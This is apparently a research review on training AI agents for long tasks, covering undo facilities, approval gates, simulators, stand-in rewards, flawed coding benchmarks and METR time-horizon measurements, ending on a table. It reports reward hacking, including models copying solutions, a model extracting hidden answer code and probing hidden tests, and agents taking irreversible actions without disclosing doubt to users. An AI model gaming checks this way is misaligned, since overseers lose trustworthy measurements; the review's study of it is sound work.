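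Even a good undo facility helps only if somebody notices the mistake. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports on a file system that lets coding agents reverse their changes. Agents used it to do so in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and only 3 of those 66 ended in harm. Of the 36 runs in which they didn't, 33 ended in harm. The agents chose when to reverse a change, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that they had more trouble recognising mistakes than repairing them.

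### Asking for approval

A person can approve irreversible steps before the agent takes them, but often the tool doesn't require this. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) estimates that 90% of the destructive tools available to agents have no confirmation step on the server that provides them (95% confidence interval 82–95%), although the program running the agent may still require approval.

An owner who receives dozens of approval requests a day may start approving them unread. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes by how well a user could reverse their effects, and put 21.5% in the strictest class. Applied to 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack, their rules would have interrupted about 1.6 times per run, nearly the same as if they had required approval before every change. The classifications are provisional. An AI system helped draft them, and when one of the two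 researchers reviewed 148, also with AI assistance, his rating matched in only 75 cases and was usually stricter in the rest.

Software can do some of the approving, but blocking more commands doesn't necessarily prevent more harm. In *Shall We Approve?*, the approver TS-Guard blocked 38.9% of commands in one set of tasks but stopped the harmful command in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks. Another approver, Caper, blocked 12.8% of commands and stopped the harmful one in 84.3% of dangerous tasks, and it raised false alarms on 1.0% of matching harmless tasks.

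### Whether agents recognise irreversible steps

An agent that recognised irreversible steps could ask for approval only before taking them. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) uses the term "irreversibility blindness" for the opposite case, in which an agent treats a "Confirm Delete" button just like "Next". *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the benchmarks it reviews count an action as correct if it completes the task, even if it cannot be undone. A training reward built the same way would give an agent no reason to prefer actions that can be undone.

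*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, a single changed detail means the agent should carry out one task and hold back from the other. It gets credit only for handling both correctly, so constant refusal scores zero and acting at random scores at most 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. Some agents cancelled a flight before finding that no suitable replacement existed. But about half of the pairs asked only for information, so the score also covers mistakes that change nothing. The paper found that knowing when to hold back had little to do with general skill at tasks, and concluded that greater capability alone wouldn't close the gap.

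A narrower test from November 2026 shows a large improvement in newer models. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation, which could not be undone. In some versions two reservations matched, so the agent should have asked which one she meant.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier models acted | Three newest models acted |
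|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| Both matching reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |

The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, looked up the second reservation whenever the search gave a count. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing an agent can read shows whether there is one reservation or two, it will act before asking anything equally often in both cases, so the last row isn't a failure of judgement. Adding a note that other reservations might match reduced the newest models' rate of acting to between 3% and 14%, but it made them just as cautious when only one reservation existed.

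Among 13 of the earlier models, those that had held back acted more often when the action could be undone. But 11 of the 12 that acted despite a count of two told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs. Users therefore usually didn't know they might have a reason to undo the action.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reconstructed real incidents, including the Replit deletion. In the Replit reconstruction, two coding products, Codex CLI with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked for permission and did no harm in three sessions each. Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one of three sessions when run in the researchers' own harness. Both products repeated another incident, a deletion involving placeholder files, in every session. Across the other nine incidents, including Replit, each product completed 27 sessions without harm. By the formula for rare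 disasters, 27 harmless sessions rule out only harm rates above about 10%.

### Learning without resets

People also learn without resets. Moldovan and Abbeel mention beginners with model helicopters, who lift off slightly and land immediately, and drivers who practise on snow in a wide open space. Skiers avoid a valley with no lift back up. They don't know exactly what will go wrong, but they keep the likely mistakes small. A shop agent can do the same by ordering 20 candles before it orders 400, or by negotiating a lease with a break clause.

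The theorems set the tightest limits on learners that know nothing in advance, but in practice there is usually some warning about which actions are dangerous. A language model has read about uninsured shops burning down and landlords evicting tenants who don't pay, so it doesn't need to go without insurance or skip the rent to learn the consequences. This knowledge is least reliable for dangers that few people have written about.

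*Task-State Governance* (2026) calls an action *compensatable* if it has lasting effects that a later action can offset. Many business mistakes are compensatable. For example, a shop can sell surplus stock at a discount or refund an overcharged customer. But the discount loses money and the refunded customer may not come back, so enough small mistakes can still lead to bankruptcy.

If a typical mistake costs $500, the shop's $100,000 pays for 200 of them. A person who learns something from each mistake may well succeed within that budget. Reinforcement learning can use several times that many attempts in a single training step.

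## Simulators, built environments and stand-in rewards

Developers avoid most of these difficulties by replacing the open goal with a narrower training task that has a defined list of tools, returns a score within minutes and can be restarted at any time. The agent can then make thousands of mistakes with few consequences. But it learns whatever the substitute task rewards, including behaviour the builders rewarded by mistake.

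### Building a training environment

Suppose a developer wants an agent to practise stock control for the shop. The developer first creates a starting state, which might be a database of 300 products, their stock levels, 40 suppliers and an inbox of old emails. The developer then adds tools, such as commands that look up stock, place an order or send a message. A program carries out each command and updates the database, so every action has a known effect.

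The task is a written instruction, such as "Order enough candles for the month from the cheapest supplier that can deliver by Friday." The checker is a program that inspects the database afterwards and passes the attempt if there is exactly one new order, for 180 to 220 candles from the right supplier, and nothing else has changed. The reset restores the saved database in seconds, and hundreds of copies of the environment can run at once.

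This gives one part of the shop a clearly defined search space. It also settles some of the owner's harder questions in advance, such as whether to sell candles at all.

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies for Epoch AI, describe real examples with the same parts. In a copy of Airbnb, the agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates, and a grader checks its answer. A copy of Excel might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one because setting up another project takes little work.

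The builder then has to adjust the difficulty so that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible, so the builder needs another person to solve it without seeing the answer. Once the model passes about 70% of the time, the developer may drop the task for harder ones.

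### Who builds environments and what they cost

Specialised start-ups sell environments, as do companies such as Mercor and Surge that used to supply mainly human-labelled data. AI developers also build their own, and they probably get others through partnerships with the makers of real products, such as OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe, though the details aren't public.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that a copy of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a good copy of a complex product such as Slack, a workplace messaging program, costs about $300,000. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, and exclusive rights make a deal four or five times as expensive. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computation per task.

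At those prices, a $300,000 environment with 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each costs $1.3 million. Computation adds $2.4 million, and the total of $3.7 million is far less than the $100 million in starting capital for a thousand real shops.

Quality seems to be a tighter constraint than money. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, much less than the $19 billion that OpenAI's research computation is projected to cost in 2026. Barber and Denain's interviewees had more trouble managing a growing number of task writers and checking their work. One researcher said that many copies of websites are too buggy to be useful.

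### How a policy learns the simulator's errors

A simulator predicts what would happen if the agent acted in the real world, and every simulator gets some predictions wrong. Training makes these errors matter more, because an agent can score well either by acting well or by choosing actions that turn out better in the simulator than they would in reality. Suppose the customers in a simulated shop never mind waiting. An agent that dismisses half the staff saves their wages and loses no sales, so training reinforces the dismissals.

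Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, separate the error in a predicted score into two parts:

r̂(τ) = r(τ) + b(τ) + ξ(τ)

Here τ is an attempt, r(τ) its real score and r̂(τ) the predicted one. The noise, ξ, averages out over many predictions, but the bias, b, doesn't. If a simulator always overstates the demand for candles by 20%, simulating a million years won't correct the error. Yang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best possible one. Part of that limit grows with the square of the largest bias, and further training doesn't reduce that part. This doesn't prove that a biased simulator always reduces performance, but one did in their experiments.

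They trained agents to write machine-learning programs for Kaggle, a site that hosts data-prediction competitions. Running each program occupies a graphics processor, so they had a fixed copy of the agent's original model read the program and predict its score. The results below are for an agent with 9 billion parameters, and the test scores are average leaderboard percentiles.

| Source of the score in training | Processor-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
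|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real runs | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predictions | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Corrected predictions and about 10% real runs | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

To correct the predicted scores, the training program uses attempts that have both a real and a predicted score to learn how to make predictions more realistic. It also gives the real runs more weight when the predictions are poor. Without these corrections, the same mixture scored only 16.8 and 29.5. The experiment doesn't show whether agents exploited generous predictions or simply learned from wrong ones.

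The method needs real results throughout training. A Kaggle program produces one as soon as it has run, but a shop agent would still have to wait a year for its 10%.

### Simulating people, markets and rivals

Simulators for cars and robots can draw on the laws of physics, but no comparable laws predict how customers behave, so developers often have a language model play the customer. In the customer-service test τ-bench, for example, the model plays people who want to change a flight or return an order.

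Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave all their details at once and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, which inflated the agents' success rates. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of resemblance to human behaviour and feedback, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

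The error from testing agents with simulated customers varies, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that these tests underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that played the customer also moved success rates by up to 9 percentage points.

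In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model after further training on messages real people had sent to chatbots. Two other models scored the conversations, and afterwards 283 people compared the assistants.

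The assistant that practised with the role-playing model scored higher in training, but people preferred it to the original assistant only 50.6% of the time, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The assistant that practised with the simulated user based on real messages won 58.1% of its comparisons with the original. A larger role-playing model didn't produce a better assistant. On a separate benchmark, the gap between the two trained assistants was widest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, and was not statistically significant in maths or coding.

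Without such an experiment, it is hard to tell which simulator will train an agent well. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 for resemblance to people, below most of the general-purpose models. Yet Suh and colleagues followed UserLM's method to build their more successful simulator. The two results are not directly comparable, because customer service differs from open conversation, but they suggest that a simulator's resemblance score may be a poor guide to how well it trains agents.

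A shop simulator also has to model markets and rivals. A simulated rival built from past records will react as rivals reacted to past prices, but the records contain no reactions to offers that nobody had made. A real rival may also change its strategy once it recognises the agent's strategy. A simulated vending business lets agents practise pricing, but its designers have to decide how buyers and suppliers respond.

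### Language models as the environment

Writing a program for every website and tool takes a lot of work, so some developers use a language model to simulate the whole environment. The agent writes a command, and the model writes what the computer would have returned. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), a model simulates both the customer and the tools, and a model also assigns the reward. A model's error about how refunds work, for example, could therefore affect the simulated customer, the tool outputs and the reward at once.

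The Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained a model specifically to predict what terminals, websites and other tools would return, using over 10 million records of agents' interactions with real environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that the model slightly outperformed every model it was compared with. But it averaged only 58.7 out of 100, and it scored 37.8 on web search, where the content keeps changing.

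Even so, agents that practised in these imperfect environments improved on tests outside them. After one agent trained in 4,000 simulated office and computer environments, its score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. A general-purpose model in the same role produced almost no gain.

The simulator also needed detailed information about what it was simulating. When the simulator had to improvise the responses of software tools, the agent's score on a test called Tool Decathlon fell from 32.4 to 31.5. The score rose to 36.1 when the researchers gave the simulator the hidden contents of databases and told it which errors to introduce. On another tool-use test, MCPMark, providing these details raised the score after training from 24.6 to 33.8.

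Training in a simulator can work better than training in the real environment. Agents that practised searching a simulated web scored 50.3% on a test of collecting facts from the real web, while agents that practised with a live search engine scored 45.6%. The comparison covers only the first 60 training steps. The simulator probably helped by making the task harder. Its search results left out the full answer, so the agent learned to open pages and read them, while the agent with the real search engine learned to do so less often.

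Learning to predict an environment can also help an agent act in it. The Qwen Team trained a model only to predict what would happen after a command, without tool use. Its score on a test of computer terminal work rose from 33.3% to 39.6%, and the predictions it made while working became more accurate. *EnvACE* (2026) similarly includes the agent's own predictions of the environment's responses in its training.

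Another approach keeps the original environment but adds hints. In *Environments as Scaffold* (Yuan, Jin and Cao, 2026), agents practised simple science experiments and tool use in simulation. During the first half of training, the environment sometimes provided a suggested action, such as entering the laboratory. During the second half, it sometimes provided extra information, such as how much of the task was complete. On tests without these hints, the agents scored an average of 2.82 percentage points higher than agents trained without them.

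However, some agents became worse at noticing when a request lacked essential information. One agent's score on such tasks fell from 41% to 34%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the hints made agents too inclined to go ahead. That would be dangerous in a shop that sometimes has to question an order before paying for it.

### Stand-in rewards

A *stand-in reward* is a quick, measurable score that replaces the slow result that matters. Some score progress during an episode. Yang and colleagues tested one of these on a simulated robot arm, using a separate model to estimate the arm's progress from eight images of each attempt. Learning from final success alone raised the arm's success rate from 37.4% to 38.3%, learning from the progress estimates alone raised it to 39.2%, and combining the two, with corrections for the estimates' errors, raised it to 41.2%.

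Other stand-in rewards come from a *rubric*, a list of criteria that another model uses to mark the finished work. The criteria for a supplier email might be that it names the product, gives a delivery date and stays polite. Rubrics make it possible to score work that no program can check exactly, but the marking model can be biased. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 overrated the overall quality of customer-service conversations by 18% of the rating scale, compared with the ratings of the people who had taken part. Exact rules had a different weakness, as the results of τ-bench's check of the final database were largely unrelated to people's opinions of the service.

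Suh and colleagues used different models to grade the work in training and in testing, because an assistant can learn to produce whatever one particular model grades highly. Switching models can reveal this problem, but it doesn't help if all the models' grades differ from what customers want in the same way.

### When an early indicator is valid

A shop could also use its first month's sales as an early indicator of the year's profit. Such an indicator is valid only if it carries the whole effect of the agent's action on the final result. In other words, once the indicator's value is known, knowing which action produced it must not change the expected result:

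E[Y | S = s, A = a] = E[Y | S = s], for every action *a*

Here Y is the year's profit, S is the first month's sales and A is the agent's action. Suppose candles cost the shop $6 each and normally sell for $10. The agent can increase sales with a better window display or a 30% discount.

| First month | Candles sold | Sales | Sales minus cost of candles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2,000 | $20,000 | $8,000 |
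| Better display | 2,450 | $24,500 | $9,800 |
| 30% discount | 3,500 | $24,500 | $3,500 |

The display and the discount get the same score, although the discount leaves the shop $6,300 worse off. The difference may grow in the second month, because customers who stocked up on discounted candles won't need more. Sales therefore violate the condition when the agent uses discounts to increase them.

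Past data may not show the problem. In a town where no shop had ever discounted, sales would predict profit very well, because every $10 of sales would leave $4 after the cost of the candles. That relationship no longer holds once the system learns during training to offer discounts.

The developer could score the first month's profit instead, which would account for the discount. But the agent could then raise its score by skipping insurance or delaying repairs, which cost nothing until later. Adding more indicators, such as repeat customers and complaints, makes the score harder to game. To find out whether the expanded score is valid, the developer has to compare it with final results from the new policy, which take a year.

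### When easy checks are wrong

Even tasks with fast, exact checkers are often scored wrongly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real projects. The AI system has to write a fix for each one, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Three expert engineers reviewed every problem before it entered the set.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test required a specific function name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include.

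The 138 problems weren't a random sample, because models fail more often on problems with faulty tests. About 82 of them were flawed, or 16% of the full set, though the rest of the set may contain more. The audit also found that the models' training text included some of the problems and solutions. GPT-5.2 solved one nearly impossible problem after recalling an option that was in the software's release notes but that only the hidden tests required.

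OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% broken, and one by engineers found 34.1%. By then, the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% were broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

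They could have done so in several ways. Some tests were too weak and accepted incomplete fixes. Engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. A model may also guess or remember a detail that an overly strict test requires. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

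Both sets are benchmarks, but developers build training tasks from similar material. In training, a test that rejects every correct fix wastes the attempts, because they all score zero. A weak test does more harm. If two of eight attempts fix a bug completely, two fix it partly, and the test passes all four, GRPO reinforces the partial fixes as strongly as the complete ones.

Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for a model earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Cursor's Composer did this when it issued invalid commands to avoid penalties, and METR has found models cheating in its measurements. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as their most important standard of quality. For example, a coding agent might search the internet for the solution or open a later version of the project that already contains it. Builders block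 these shortcuts one at a time, over many rounds of testing. Barber and Denain report that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, though the interviews don't include a rate.

### How much work environments can cover

Environments have spread quickly from maths and code to office tasks, which supports the view that they will cover most valuable work. One founder told Barber and Denain that demand for environments based on business software would "explode", because the work is valuable and easy to measure. Developers also don't need a separate environment for every job if tasks share skills. When the Qwen Team trained a model with no previous simulator training to predict only terminal sessions, its predictions also improved for software projects, web search and other tools.

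One objection to built environments is that their builders choose tasks they can score, and so leave out what makes open goals hard. A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked whether an environment for a month-long job would itself have to last a month, and how it could capture the complexity of dealing with real people. Skills may also carry over poorly from one task to another. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities.

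In the shop, environments could cover most of the 50 daily decisions, because a checker can score the results of orders, refunds and routine messages. They would help less with choosing a location or deciding how much Christmas stock to buy, because those results depend on how customers and rivals behave over months. Suh and colleagues' results support this division, since a realistic simulated user mattered most in open-ended conversation and made no clear difference in maths or coding. Few decisions may be this hard to simulate, but a single lease or Christmas order can cost more than the shop saves by handling refunds well for a year.

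## Whether skill on short tasks carries over to long ones

Simulators can prepare an agent for most of a shop's daily decisions, but nobody can build thousands of realistic years for it to practise on. To manage a whole year well, an agent will have to rely largely on skills it learned in episodes of minutes or hours.

### Stretching a short-range skill

Suppose an agent has learned to run a business well for 100 days and now has to run one for 10,000 days, or about 27 years. It could apply what it learned to the longer task in several ways.

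One option for an AI system is to reason its way to a plan. A person who has never signed a ten-year lease can still work out from the rent and the likely sales whether a shop can afford one. Deduction often works in unfamiliar situations, but its conclusions are only as good as the facts it starts from, and the person can't deduce how the shop's street will change during the lease.

The agent could also chain short-range predictions. If it can predict next week's cash, stock and customer demand from this week's, it can feed each prediction back in to predict any number of weeks ahead, but small biases compound. A model that overestimates sales by an extra 0.1% each day is about 10% too high after 100 days and too high by a factor of about 22,000 after 10,000 days. The agent can replace its predictions with observations as the days pass, so the errors mainly affect decisions it has to make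 early, such as the lease.

A third way requires little foresight. Whatever the distant goal, it usually helps to have more money, a good reputation and reliable suppliers. An agent running a business with 10,000 days left can spend today building these up, and tomorrow it faces the same problem with 9,999 days left. If a 100-day policy always leaves the business stronger, the agent can repeat it 100 times. This fails when the best long-term choice looks bad for the first 100 days, as when a shop trains an apprentice who will be useful in two years.

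The agent may also have learned to plan in layers, grouping minutes into hours and hours into days. The same procedure might group months into years. Going from one second to 100 days spans nearly seven factors of ten, and going from 100 days to 10,000 adds two more.

A developer can encourage such methods by lengthening the episodes in stages, from 3 seconds to 30 seconds to 5 minutes. Each stage removes habits that work only on shorter episodes. The habits that remain have kept working through several increases in length, which is a reason, though not proof, to expect them to work on even longer episodes. The QUEST research agent, which could work for more turns than any of its training episodes had, is a modest example.

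Even if the skill carries over to long tasks, the intended goal may not. An agent trained to raise monthly sales because they are easy to measure might use its long-range skill to raise sales for 27 years at the expense of profit.

### What the world-model theorem proves

Reasoning and chained predictions both depend on knowing how the world responds to actions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that is good enough at goals requiring many steps must have this knowledge. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability of each possible next situation, given the current situation and the action taken.

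Their proof covers a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent always sees the current state, the probabilities never change and every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives goals made of up to *n* sub-goals in a set order, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of any true probability P, with an error of at most

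|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a new window display draws a queue on 30% of days. If the agent can handle goals with 101 sub-goals and δ is 0.1, its choices reveal this probability to within about 7 percentage points. With 10,001 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.7 points.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. It has to put up the display 100 times, and its first action commits it either to getting a queue at most 40 times or to getting a queue more than 40 times. A competent agent picks the more likely bet. A researcher can repeat the choice with other thresholds to find where the agent switches bets, which is close to 30. The agent's policy therefore contains the probability of a queue, even if its developers never trained it to predict anything.

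The theorem assumes an agent that already succeeds at long goals. It doesn't show that practice on short tasks will produce such an agent, or that any particular training method will teach it a world model. Richens and colleagues also show that an agent can be perfect at goals that depend only on the immediate result of its next action, even though its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. Excellent results on one-step tasks therefore don't guarantee that an agent has the knowledge that long tasks require.

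Both sides of the debate can use this result. The proof requires an agent to succeed at only a small set of simple goals, so practice on a modest range of tasks might force it to learn a model that it could use for many others. But if broad competence requires an accurate model of the world, training for it is at least as hard as learning that model. Richens and colleagues conclude that where learning the model in advance isn't feasible, an agent will have to learn on the job, at whatever speed the world responds. An agent running a shop would therefore still face the slow feedback that made training difficult in the first place.

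The assumptions also describe an easier setting than a real shop. They rule out states the agent can't leave, so bankruptcy can't be permanent. The model may also be inaccurate about rare events. If the probability of a fire is 0.1%, the same bound with 101 sub-goals allows an estimate anywhere from zero to almost six times the true figure.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of their procedure on agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and to worlds they can only partly observe. The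 extension still assumes a finite world without traps.

### How errors compound

The simplest argument against carry-over is arithmetic. If a task takes 100 steps, the agent has to get every one right, and it does so 99% of the time, its chance of finishing is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. Over the shop's 18,000 decisions, the same reliability would give a chance of about 1 in 66 million. An agent that looks almost flawless on single steps can therefore fail most long tasks.

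Real shops survive because a single mistake seldom ruins them, whereas the formula assumes that any error makes the task fail. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of those errors before they matter, only 0.1% of steps end badly, and its chance of finishing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. Making a tenth as many errors would raise it by the same amount. But the agent has to notice its errors before it can repair them, and the coding agents in the file-system study seemed to struggle with this.

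How much errors compound over a long task therefore depends as much on how often agents recover from mistakes as on how accurate they are at each step. To find out how often agents recover, researchers have to give them long tasks and count the successes.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements are the best-known attempt to compare AI performance on short and long tasks. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. One 8-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

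To time the tasks, METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. The researchers then ran each AI agent about eight times per task and fitted a curve to its results:

P(success) = σ( β (log h − log t) )

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is S-shaped and equals one half when *t* equals *h*.

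A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can be left to work. Agents typically finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the parts of a long task must depend on one another, as when each fix to a complex program exposes a new fault. By that standard, much of a year of running a shop is a short task done many times, and only a few tasks, such as saving enough cash to pay for the Christmas stock, last the whole year.

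In January 2026, METR moved to a suite of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. On this suite, METR (2026) put the 50% time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary account, gives the corrected values for later models from METR's data file, along with the lengths at which the models succeed 80% of the time:

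| Model | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | 80% time horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

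METR reported the last 50% figure only as "at least 16 hours", because it considers measurements above that length unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and relied on estimates for the rest. In early October 2026, the data file still had no values for any later model.

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025, and METR's current fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days. Published training episodes have stayed much shorter than the longest tasks used in these measurements, so some of the growth probably comes from skill that carried over from shorter tasks.

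### A constant chance of failure

When METR first published its data, Toby Ord looked for a simple rule behind the fall in success on longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

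P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% time horizon. An agent that completes half of all 8-hour tasks would complete a quarter of 16-hour tasks. This would happen if a task were a chain of sub-tasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole, and it would suggest that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes.

The rule fixes the relation between time horizons at different levels of reliability. The 50% horizon should be

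ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1

times the 80% horizon. The first data fitted fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 4, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

Every ratio in the table above is larger than 3.1. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rule predicts an 80% horizon of almost four hours, more than three times the measured 70 minutes. The gap is too consistent to ignore, although the uncertainty about any one model is wide enough that it could explain much of that model's gap. The six ratios also aren't independent tests, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's result in the same direction.

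It could arise even if Ord's rule held for every individual task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at about 40 minutes and to 50% at about three hours, a ratio of 4.5. The rate drops quickly at first because the agent fails many of the hard tasks, then more slowly because it still succeeds at most of the easy ones. Ord had pointed out this possibility in a footnote, and METR's data suggest that tasks do differ in this way. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

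Another explanation is that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a standard formula from survival analysis that has an extra parameter, *k*:

P(success) = exp( −(t/λ)^k )

λ sets the time scale. When *k* is 1, the risk is constant, as in Ord's model, and when *k* is below 1, it declines over time. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones, and 0.37 for people. Better models had a lower risk of failure overall, but their *k* was no closer to the human value.

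In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that the risk probably isn't constant and put the typical *k* for AI agents near 0.6. That value implies a ratio of about 6.6 between the 50% and 80% horizons, close to most of the table. For an agent with a 12-hour time horizon, the two models lead to quite different expectations:

| | Constant risk (*k* = 1) | Declining risk (*k* = 0.6) |
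|---|---|---|
| Success on a 24-hour task | 25% | 35% |
| Success on a 1-hour task | 94% | 86% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |

So the newer model is more hopeful about very long tasks and gloomier about short ones that have to go right nearly every time.

The data can't distinguish a declining risk of failure from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Hamilton observes that a task's length and its difficulty are almost the same thing in METR's suite, and the curve relates success to the length of the whole task, not to the moment when an agent went wrong. METR's curve fits about as well as Hamilton's, and better for seven of 14 models, but it predicts a time horizon about 20 times longer at 99% reliability. Hamilton estimates that settling such differences would take well over 10,000 tasks. Ord is still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5. He expected a more human-like *k*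 from its strong result at 50% reliability and average result at 80%, but its estimated *k* was similar to those of other models.

People in METR's study completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. If their risk of failure had stayed constant throughout a task, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. They may have been better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes. However, the group also included people of different ability, which makes success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer, just as mixing tasks does.

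### When agents cheat on the test

By mid-2026, cheating had made the measurements harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests checked.

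| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

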